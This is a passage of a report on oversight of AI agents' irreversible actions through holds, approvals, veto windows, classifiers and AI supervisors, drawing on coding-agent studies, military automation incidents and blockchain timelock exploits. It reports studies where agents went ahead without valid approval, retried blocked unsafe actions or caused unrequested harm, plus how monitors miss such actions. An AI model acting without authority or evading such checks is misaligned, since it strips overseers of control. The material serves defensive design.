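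A status check can also miss an action that is still in progress. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, strong models told to act exactly once repeated an action in 56% of episodes where this happened, compared with 0.5% of episodes where a lookup could show that the first attempt had worked. Similarly, a payment that a colleague submits at 11:58 may be missing from the bank's list of completed payments at 12:00, so the proxy should also check pending payments.

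The agent can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered the approval or one of the conditions during the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. The agent could not see some of the alterations, but GPT still missed eight of the 14 that it could have discovered with its tools, and Sonnet missed nine. With a timely notice, GPT went ahead without authority in one run and Sonnet in none. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, still did so in 10 runs, down from 34. Telling the agent about a change helps, but the proxy still has to enforce the check.

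### What an approval covers and how long it lasts

The fingerprint described earlier ties an approval to one exact request. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, for flaws since fixed, that show how approvals fail in real agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user could approve a command that runs a script, and the product would still run the command after someone had rewritten the script.

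An approval should therefore also cover the facts that the reviewer relied on. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a design that stores the approved content along with the evidence shown to the reviewer and the policy version in force. Any later change to that content invalidates the approval and returns the decision to review. If the reviewer edits the request, the approval covers the edited version. They have tested the design on reconstructed records of past work but not yet in a live approval system.

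The rule should apply only to material terms, or a corrected phone number would force the reviewer to start again. A term is material if changing it could have changed the reviewer's decision. The European payment rule in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* covers two such terms, the amount and the payee. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, adds the destination and the payment instructions. For the supplier payment, the invoice and the account number are also material.

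Each approval should also work only once. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 10,152 trials in which an agent couldn't tell whether its action had succeeded. In 39.8% of them, the agent proposed an equivalent action. Many systems issue a single-use token for each approved action, but a system that tracks only the token may issue a second one under the same approval. Marking the approval itself as used, as EffectMatch does, prevents this.

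An expiry time limits how old the reviewer's information can be. If the proxy pays as soon as someone approves, the approval is only seconds old, but the facts behind it may be older. A reviewer who approves at 13:30 may be relying on an announcement from 10:00. The expiry period should therefore start when the proxy reads the facts, and the screen should refresh them when the reviewer opens the announcement. Expiry matters more when an approved payment has to wait for a second reviewer, a payment date or the end of an outage.

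AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. How long an approval stays good also depends on how quickly the facts change. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) estimates that time by dividing the remaining safety margin by the recent rate of change. If a payment would leave €6,000 above the company's minimum balance, and the balance has been moving by about €2,000 an hour, the approval is good for roughly three hours.

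In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight simulator steps later. Giving approvals estimated expiry times reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. The method suits values that drift, like a balance. It can't predict a sudden event, such as the company blocking a supplier for suspected fraud, so even an unexpired approval still needs to be checked at release.

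### Release conditions for the €18,000 payment

Suppose the supplier confirms the new account by phone and the reviewer approves the payment. Immediately before sending it, the proxy tests these conditions:

| Condition | Where the proxy looks | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| The request matches the approved one exactly | Fingerprints | Cancel and raise an alarm |
| The approval is unexpired and unused, and nobody has withdrawn it | Approval record | New review |
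| The reviewer may still approve this amount | Staff permissions | New review by someone else |
| Nobody has paid the invoice or started to | Ledger, other holds, and the bank's completed and pending payments | Cancel |
| The company still owes €18,000 on the invoice | Invoice, credit notes and disputes | New review with the correct amount |
| The supplier file still shows the account number confirmed by phone | Supplier file | New review and another call |
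| The company has not blocked the supplier | Supplier file | Cancel |
| The payment fits within the remaining daily limit | Today's payments | New review |
| The balance covers this and all other held payments | Bank and open holds | New review once there is enough money |
| No other field has changed, apart from those known to be harmless | Versions recorded for the announcement | New review |

For a new review, the proxy cancels the hold and the agent submits a new request. The new announcement should show the old and new values side by side, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for the difference. If the proxy can't test a condition because the bank's system is down, it can retry for a few minutes, but if the retries fail, it must treat the condition as false.

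Because the €900 payment has no approval to check, the proxy confirms that it delivered the announcement and that people could cancel throughout the hold. If a material term changes at 11:55, the new request needs a full two-hour window, because otherwise reviewers would have only five minutes to object to the new terms.

The proxy can also test the conditions whenever a relevant record changes and warn the reviewer early, as long as it repeats every test at release. When a test fails, the proxy should tell the agent which one. Zheng and colleagues measured how often four small models retried an unsafe action after it was blocked. Models that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried after 48.2% of blocks. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.

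## Whether reviewers stop bad actions, and how to test them

A release check looks for changes during the hold, so it can miss a payment that was bad from the start. If a thief's account number was in the supplier file at 10:00 and is still there at 14:00, the check finds no change. A person has to read the announcement and notice the problem. The catch rate is how often people do this, and it was the number that mattered most in the model of the hold's cost.

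### Approval prompts in a coding tool

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

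The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a language model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so together they would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may be due partly to fatigue and partly to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Fatigue can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

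In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips the prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether it applies to a payment hold, since the testers weren't protecting their own code or money and each prompt interrupted their work until they answered it. An accounts employee with an hour to check a payment, and an announcement that highlights the new account number, should do better.

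The study tested approval prompts rather than timed holds, so a tester who ignored a prompt didn't approve the command. Under a timed hold, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer cancels it, so a reviewer who isn't paying attention can let a harmful action through by doing nothing.

### Experiments with a countdown

Mitchell and colleagues tested a veto window at MIT in 2005. Twelve operators each supervised four simulated drones through two 30-minute missions, a slow one with seven changes of plan and a fast one with 13. Three operators worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself. A box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, and the operator could veto the action. At the other three levels, operators armed and fired by hand, with different amounts of planning help.

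At the veto level, drones spent the least time waiting for their operators, and the operators had the best grasp of the current situation. In the fast missions, their overall scores were also significantly higher than at one of the other levels.

The researchers also counted how often a drone destroyed a target that new orders had removed from the list. This happened once in the slow missions and seven times in the fast ones. Operators with the veto window made more of these errors than those at the two middle levels, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to complacency, but operators who did everything by hand made the most. With only eight errors and three operators per level, the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.88). The difference between slow and fast missions was significant, so the experiment is better evidence that a fast pace causes errors than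 that a veto window does.

The missions offered about 60 opportunities to destroy a removed target, so the operators avoided the error roughly 87% of the time. They probably did much better than the coding testers because a red message and a sound alerted them when a target came off the list, while the testers had to recognise the danger themselves. A payment proxy can't identify bad payments, but it can highlight facts such as a recently changed account number.

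The operators rarely used the veto box. They correctly stopped the computer from arming or firing 13 times, but used the box for only five of those. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators saw firing as the computer's job and planning as their own. A payment screen could use this tendency by letting the reviewer mark an account number as unverified, which would cancel every pending payment to it.

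Drones waited mostly because operators hadn't noticed that they needed attention. This caused 63% of the waiting time in the slow missions and 72% in the fast ones, far more than operators dealing with problems or finishing other work first. If payment reviewers behave similarly, a clearer alert will save more time than a faster approval screen.

People can respond to a countdown quickly when the question is simple. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern gave six pilots a simulated drone that received collision warnings. In one condition, the computer proposed an altitude change and made it after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it. Pilots responded in 3.45 seconds on average, compared with more than 10 seconds when they had to enter the change themselves. They also followed about 90% of the warnings, compared with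 64% and 74% in the two conditions without a proposed change.

However, every change that the computer proposed was the one the warning called for, so a pilot who accepted everything without reading it would have had a perfect score. The experiment shows that pilots can answer within five seconds, but not that they can recognise a bad proposal.

*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) compared approval with veto directly in a drone simulator. It found no significant difference between the two methods, or between pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally safe, and the experiments with a countdown don't establish whether a veto window lowers the catch rate, or by how much.

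### When to step in

A reviewer with a veto must also decide how much evidence is enough to justify using it. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), for a proposed air traffic system where pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to solve an imagined incident together. An aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting a climb, and nobody knew its altitude or where it would land.

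One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would cause a scramble. Controlling only the nearest ones would have left two sets of rules in the same airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded them with messages. A general warning wouldn't have helped much, because the controllers couldn't say what the silent aircraft would do. The group agreed on none of these options and eventually asked whether they had to act at all.

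Dekker and Woods conclude that a supervisor will find it hard to justify stepping in early but will have too little time after stepping in late, and that training can't remove this conflict. An automatic alarm doesn't remove it either, because its threshold is typically too low or too high. They recommend that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes an emergency.

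Payment reviewers have an easier choice, because cancelling one payment doesn't disrupt the other 39. A company can tell them that they may pause or cancel a payment on suspicion, without proof of fraud. Otherwise they may spend the hold gathering evidence and act too late.

Acting early can also destroy the evidence of whether the action was necessary. If controllers separate two aircraft early, they never learn whether the aircraft would have come too close. Dekker and Woods expect supervisors to swing between stepping in too late after a quiet period and too early after a near miss. A company can avoid this by finding out what happened after each cancellation and telling the reviewer, for example, if the supplier really had changed banks.

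### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has used both kinds of control in war. Its semi-automatic mode has an approval gate for each shot, and its automatic mode has a veto window. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the system misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

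The second shooting happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone made it ready, which was supposed to give the commanders a chance to check again before firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The officer's units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

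The order to prepare had also become the order to fire. A payment proxy would have the same flaw if an employee unfroze the queue just to look through it and the proxy released every payment whose veto window had ended during the freeze. Unfreezing should therefore extend the holds, as a restart after an outage does, and releasing payments should require a separate command.

Patriot operators also had very few real threats to practise on: the Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles, compared with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The system ran largely by itself under rules suited to heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also blamed weak communications, which could leave a battery isolated, and the very poor performance of the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft. We therefore can't tell from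 the shootings how much harm the veto rule alone caused.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, puts more weight on preparation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an Army laboratory review that also faulted the designers, who had automated functions without considering how this would affect the operators' work. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS and identifies training, processes and policies as influences on how far people defer to a machine.

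The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the system's identification of a target. A payment reviewer needs similar practice. If 0.2% of payments are bad, as in the earlier model, a reviewer who checks 40 a day will see a bad one about once every two and a half weeks, and will rarely find out the same day if they approved one by mistake.

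### Automated screening

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two stages of the classifier in the coding study. A fast stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Neither stage reads the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't use explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

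| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

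This weakness would also matter for the payment agent. The company did tell the agent to pay invoices, and the warning sign is in an email, which a classifier of this design would never read. A screen for payments should therefore also receive the facts the proxy collects, such as the age of the account number and how it got into the supplier file.

Anthropic examined real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A language model graded the harm.

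Another option is an AI supervisor that follows the whole task. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five of them in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. The supervisors reviewed recordings of 87 tasks, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without being told which were which. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw everything up to that point and could allow the action or, once per task, replace it with another.

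To measure an intervention's effect, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before the supervisor intervened. They then had the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The difference in success rates measures what the supervisor contributed, without crediting it with recoveries the agent would have made anyway.

| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing tasks | Increase in success on failing tasks, in percentage points | Interventions in 25 sound tasks |
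|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing task but rescued fewer than half of them. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early by making the agent read another document, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. When Sol had the complete recording and information that the task had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. A company therefore shouldn't choose a supervisor for how well it explains past incidents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best live supervisors.

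A payment hold only requires a supervisor to stop an action, not to find a better one, and the experiment didn't measure the ability to stop actions separately. It also covered honest mistakes by small models in one simulated business, not an agent that was hiding what it did.

The share of failing tasks was also far higher than most companies would see. If one task in 100 failed, a supervisor with the rates in the table would wrongly intervene in 4% to 32% of the sound tasks, producing roughly 4 to 32 false alarms for each real failure. These interventions did almost no harm in the simulated shop because the agent still completed the task. But if each one went to an employee, they would recreate the crowded queue that the supervisor was supposed to prevent.

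### Improving the catch rate

Holding fewer actions is the simplest remedy, and the best evidence for it is the coding study, where the share of bad actions caught fell from 17% to 5%. The reviewer of 40 payments a day will have seen more than 50 announcements early on the second day. But even a reviewer who catches 17% of bad actions misses most of them, so holding fewer actions helps mainly if the company uses the time saved for real checks, such as phoning suppliers.

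Reviewing whole plans looks promising because users reject far more plans than single commands. However, Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, and users may have rejected many because they preferred a different approach. In the MIT experiment, operators often stopped bad actions by editing the plan. But at the level where the computer also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, operators had the lowest scores in the fast missions, because they tried to improve the whole schedule and lost track of what was happening.

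Reviewing a whole plan helps a payment reviewer mainly by showing a changed account number together with the payment to that account. The reviewer should be able to reject one part of the plan without redesigning the rest. If the agent can depart from the plan, the company still needs to hold each action for review.

Automated screening can shorten the reviewer's list much further. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 20 are bad. Suppose also that a payment screen has the same error rates as Anthropic's classifier had on real coding actions. The next table compares three ways to divide the work.

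| What the reviewer sees | Payments per year | Bad payments among them | Catch rate needed to stop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 10,000 | 20 | 50% |
| Payments flagged by the fast stage | 867 | 18.7 | 54% |
| Payments flagged by both stages | 57 | 16.6 | 60% |

If the reviewer's catch rate stays the same, screening lets slightly more bad payments through, because the reviewer never sees the ones the screen misses. But the catch rate only has to rise from 50% to 54% to make up for those misses. That seems achievable when the reviewer's list shrinks from 40 payments a day to between three and four, since the reviewer can then phone every supplier on it.

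The fast stage alone may be the better choice for a company that has a reviewer. Anthropic added the slow stage to avoid interrupting users, but when the harm is severe, a person can sort the flagged payments instead. Those payments should go through an approval gate, because a warning that expires unanswered doesn't stop the payment. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the unflagged payments, or the company won't find out what the fast stage misses.

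There is less direct evidence for naming a reviewer for each shift, because none of these experiments compared a named reviewer with a shared mailbox. Naming one is still sensible because it determines whom the proxy alerts and when it calls a deputy. Other employees can keep the right to cancel.

Assigning someone to review actions doesn't give them the time or training to do it well. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Before holding a reviewer responsible for failing to catch bad payments, a company should make sure the reviewer can check payments properly.

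### A test with planted actions

The company can measure its own catch rate by adding harmless test payments to the queue. These should look like ordinary requests, and the proxy must never execute them.

1. **Write pairs of test payments.** Base the bad ones on realistic problems, such as changed bank details, a company with a similar name or a second invoice for the same delivery. Give each a sound twin that looks just as unusual, such as a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks.
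2. **Make them harmless in two ways.** Keep the list of tests where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it, and have the proxy send test payments to a dummy bank service whatever the reviewer decides. As a second protection, use account numbers that belong to the company. Leave the tests out of the real ledger and balance.
3. **Prepare for the phone call.** A careful reviewer will call the supplier. Use suppliers that have agreed to take part, or invented ones whose number reaches the people running the test.
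4. **Choose the times at random.** Cover busy and quiet periods, different weekdays and every reviewer. Tell reviewers that tests occur, but not when.
5. **Record four times for each test.** These are when the announcement arrived, when someone first opened it, when that person decided and when the hold ended.
6. **Give the answer promptly.** Tell the reviewer the result after the decision or the end of the hold, and discuss what the announcement could have shown more clearly.

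Before the real test, the company should run the bad payments through the proxy with nobody reviewing them. If the release check already blocks the duplicate invoice, the reviewer shouldn't get credit for stopping it. Canale and Soulis replayed the original action for the same reason.

Here are the main measures, with invented results for 60 bad payments and 60 sound ones:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
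|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | From delivery to first opening | Median of 40 minutes; 10% unopened when the hold ended |
| Catch rate | Bad payments stopped, divided by bad payments opened in time | 27 of 54, or 50% |
| Overall protection | Bad payments stopped, divided by all bad payments | 27 of 60, or 45% |
| Wrongly cancelled actions | Sound payments cancelled, divided by sound payments opened in time | 3 of 54, or 6% |

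The catch rate and overall protection differ because reviewers never opened six of the bad payments in time. Better alerts or a deputy might fix that. The 27 bad payments that reviewers opened but didn't stop need a different remedy, such as a clearer announcement or more time for phone calls. The company also has to count wrongly cancelled actions, because a reviewer who cancels everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

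For ordinary payments, the real queue gives a better estimate of wrong cancellations than the unusual-looking twins. The company can follow up every real cancellation and count how many of the cancelled payments were legitimate. The test results can then replace the guesses in the formula for the length of the hold.

Planted tests can overstate how well reviewers catch real fraud. The people who write them know the company's procedures but may not think like a thief, and a thief can change methods after a failure. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the invented suppliers. New tests should therefore draw on recent fraud attempts, and a high catch rate on old tests becomes less informative over time.

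### How many tests are enough

Reviewers who open 60 bad test payments and stop all of them could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. If they miss a share m of bad payments, and each test is independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − m)^n. With m = 5% and n = 60, the chance is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have a 5% chance:

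m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60 this gives 4.9%. A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At two bad tests a week, 60 tests take 30 weeks and 300 take almost three years. Most companies therefore can't show that their reviewers miss fewer than 1% of bad payments. They can find out much sooner if reviewers miss many. If reviewers stop none of the first ten, they almost certainly catch fewer than 26% of bad payments, by the same calculation.

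Estimates are less precise when the catch rate is near 50%. If reviewers stop 30 of 60 bad payments, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 37% and 63%. Narrowing this range to five percentage points either way takes about 385 tests. Comparing two versions of the announcement is also slow. The company needs about 93 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%.

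These calculations assume the tests are independent, and repeating a test adds less information than writing a new one. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with planted instructions succeeded while the classifier was on. The shortcut would put the highest plausible success rate at about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent tests, and the limit would be about 4%. Similarly, 60 copies of one fake invoice, all sent to the same reviewer, can't show how the accounts department would handle other kinds of fraud.

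## What delays in blockchains, payments and cloud services have shown

Several older systems delay irreversible actions so that someone can stop them. Some have years of results, whereas a company may need months of test payments to learn how well its own delay works. Blockchains have the fullest record because their proposals and transactions are public. Banks, cloud providers and email programs use similar delays, but there is less public data on how often those delays help.

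### How a timelock works

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single operator can edit, so a transfer is usually final. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, control large sums of money. Many of these programs belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on changes and spending with tradable tokens. A timelock is a smart contract that enforces a minimum wait between scheduling a transaction and executing it.

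Compound, a lending service with a token called COMP, has a typical process, in which every change takes at least a week. According to its documentation, a proposal first goes through a two-day review and a three-day vote. If it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes, anyone can put it in the timelock, which starts a two-day wait. Anyone can then execute it.

The timelock can enforce the wait because it is the administrator of Compound's other contracts. As the blogger cursedid0l explains, the voting program can only queue, execute or cancel actions in the timelock. A payment proxy can enforce a wait in the same way if it alone holds the bank credentials.

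OpenZeppelin, which publishes reusable contracts, offers a general version called TimelockController. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documentation describes separate roles for proposers, who schedule operations, and executors, who run them after the wait. The contract identifies each operation by a hash of its contents, much like the fingerprint of a held payment. A proposer can also make an operation wait for another to finish, which would suit a supplier notice that depends on a payment.

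The Zodiac Delay Modifier, from the developer group Gnosis Guild, is the closest of the three to a delayed-execution proxy. It sits between a shared wallet and the add-on programs that can request transactions from that wallet, and accepts requests in the same format as the wallet does.

| Step | Compound | TimelockController | Zodiac Delay Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Anyone, once the proposal has passed its vote | A proposer | An approved add-on |
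| Minimum wait | Two days | Set by the project | Set by the owner |
| Cancel | The proposer, or anyone if the proposer no longer has enough votes to propose | A proposer or, in newer versions, a canceller | The owner, by skipping the transaction |
| Execute | Anyone | An executor, or anyone if the project allows it | Anyone, in queue order |
| Expire | 14 days after the wait ends | No expiry in the basic version | Optional |

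A smart contract can't start itself, so somebody has to call it when the wait ends. Whoever wants the transaction will make that call, so in practice the transaction still goes ahead by default. The expiry dates in the last row only limit how long the caller can put off the call.

The designs differ in what a cancellation does. TimelockController lets a proposer schedule a cancelled operation again, but the full wait restarts. Optimism, a blockchain network with its own timelock, lets each transaction be scheduled only once, because an observer could otherwise reuse the original signatures to reschedule a cancelled one. The payment proxy described earlier avoids the same problem by treating cancellation as final. Zodiac's owner cancels by moving a counter forward, so skipping the third transaction in the queue before the first two have run would discard those as well. This would work poorly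 for 40 unrelated payments a day.

A hash also protects less than it seems to if the operation points to another program whose code can change. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a May 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. The attacker won approval for a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, legitimate one but included a self-destruct function. After the vote, the attacker destroyed the approved code and put malicious code in its place.

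The delay itself also needs protection. Another implementation, OpenZeppelin's, requires any change to the minimum delay to go through the timelock like any other operation. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes an attack on UPCX, a cryptocurrency project that enforced a seven-day delay on withdrawals but let one administrator's wallet upgrade the contracts. An attacker who gained control of that wallet rewrote the withdrawal function and took 18.4 million tokens in a single transaction. Changing the length, exceptions or software of a payment proxy's hold should therefore require at least as much review as the largest payment the hold protects.

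### Beanstalk: a wait before the decisive vote

Beanstalk issued a digital currency called Bean, meant to stay worth about one dollar. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a proposed change take effect after 24 hours if holders of two thirds of the votes supported it.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* explains that the attacker first deposited enough Bean to be allowed to make a proposal. According to the security firm Halborn, the attacker then submitted two malicious proposals and waited out the day, apparently unnoticed. After that, the attacker acquired the votes with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the loan at about $1 billion, and it gave the attacker 79% of the votes. The attacker approved the theft, carried it out and repaid the loan with part of the proceeds.

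In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers, Beanstalk Farms, report that an attacker stole about $77 million of users' assets at roughly 12:24 UTC on 17 April 2022. Halborn puts the total removed at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Two days after the attack, Fortune (2022) reported that Bean was trading at about 6.5 cents. The developers had offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money if they returned the rest.

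The wait failed partly because it came before the vote. For 24 hours, the proposal had far too little support to pass, so even a member who read it might have ignored it. Once it had enough support, nobody had time to respond. Compound records each member's voting weight before voting begins and starts the two-day wait after voting ends, so votes borrowed for one transaction would be useless. A company that requires both an approval and a veto window for its largest payments should likewise start the window after the approval.

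The description was misleading too. One proposal was presented as a donation to Ukraine, and some of the stolen tokens did go to a Ukrainian donation address. Members would have had to read the code to find out where the rest would go. Letting a payment agent write its own announcement carries the same risk.

Without a wait, an attack can end before a defender has time to read the proposal. In June 2026, a project called Token of Power lost about $1.58 million because it had no timelock to impose this wait. According to Bitcoinist's *Token Of Power Governance Exploit Drains $1.58 Million In WETH, TRM Says*, the attacker proposed, approved and executed the theft in one block, the group of transactions that a blockchain adds in a single step.

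### Compound: a repair that had to wait

Compound rewards its users with COMP tokens. In September 2021, its members voted 729,781 to 0 for Proposal 62, which changed how the service calculated those rewards. The change took effect on 29 September and contained a bug that let some users claim far too much COMP. Everyone had time to find the bug during the mandatory week of review, voting and waiting, but nobody stopped the proposal.

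The same rules then slowed the repair. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that nobody had a control to switch off the rewards and that any change would take seven days. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that he put the worst possible loss at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. But CoinMarketCap reports that losses had reached 354,000 COMP by 3 October and that the bug exposed about 490,000 in all, worth some $150 million.

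According to Compound (2021), a member submitted Proposal 63 within hours of the discovery to suspend the rewards. The proposal won its vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October, before it could take effect, because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those services and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty change. By mid-October users had returned 163,000 COMP, 130,000 remained unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing. The missing tokens were worth about $60 million at the price of around $300 given in Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

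Proposal 63 is a good argument for delaying repairs too. It was an urgent repair, written within hours, and would have caused new damage. Compound's developers needed to have built and tested a way to stop the rewards before anything went wrong.

Compound does have such a control for other functions. Its members appoint a Pause Guardian, who can immediately disable borrowing, transfers and two other functions, but not reward claims. The guardian can't turn the functions back on or prevent users from repaying loans and withdrawing their money. The design resembles the payment freeze described earlier, which takes effect at once but needs approval to lift.

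### Cancellations that came in time

The cancellation of Proposal 63 shows that a delay can stop a harmful action even after everyone involved has approved it. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found nine proposals at Aave, another lending service, that passed their votes but were later cancelled. They don't say how many of the nine were harmful. At Venus, a proposal to take control of the treasury won a majority of the votes, but whoever held veto power cancelled it, leaving the treasury intact.

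Pahari and colleagues also reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired votes to pass a malicious proposal. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. However, one of the successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, went ahead even though someone could have vetoed it. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much a veto helps, and DAOs that give someone a veto may also be more careful in other ways.

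Last-minute approvals are hard to counter without a veto. In July 2024, a disputed proposal at Compound passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, and 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the final 34 minutes. Two similar proposals had already failed, so members probably expected this one to fail too. Nobody had the power to veto it, and Compound appointed someone with that power afterwards. Three other DAOs in the study automatically extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required turnout late, which gives opponents time to respond.

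A delay can help defenders even when they can't veto an action. In November 2023, two attackers separately tried to take the remaining funds of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment project. Its members narrowly voted down the first attempt. They lacked the votes to defeat the second, but they had already submitted a proposal that would lock up the funds forever and take effect before the attacker's. The attacker settled for about $10,000 and withdrew. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox tactics, so it isn't a model for other projects.

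A delay can also stop honest mistakes. On 1 December 2026, the operators of the XRP Ledger, a payments blockchain, withdrew their votes for an upgrade that would have added lending. *XRPL operators abort on-chain lending at the eleventh hour* (Wise, 2026) reports that they acted on findings from verifying the software and postponed the feature until 2027. The operators didn't say what the findings were, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

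### Public proposals that nobody read

These rescues all depended on someone paying attention. In the summer of 2026, a proposal to take the treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK was public for about a week. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, it listed only two actions, one of them a transfer of 4.4 trillion tokens to a particular address. One holder supplied almost all the votes, six others voted, and the treasury lost more than $21 million.

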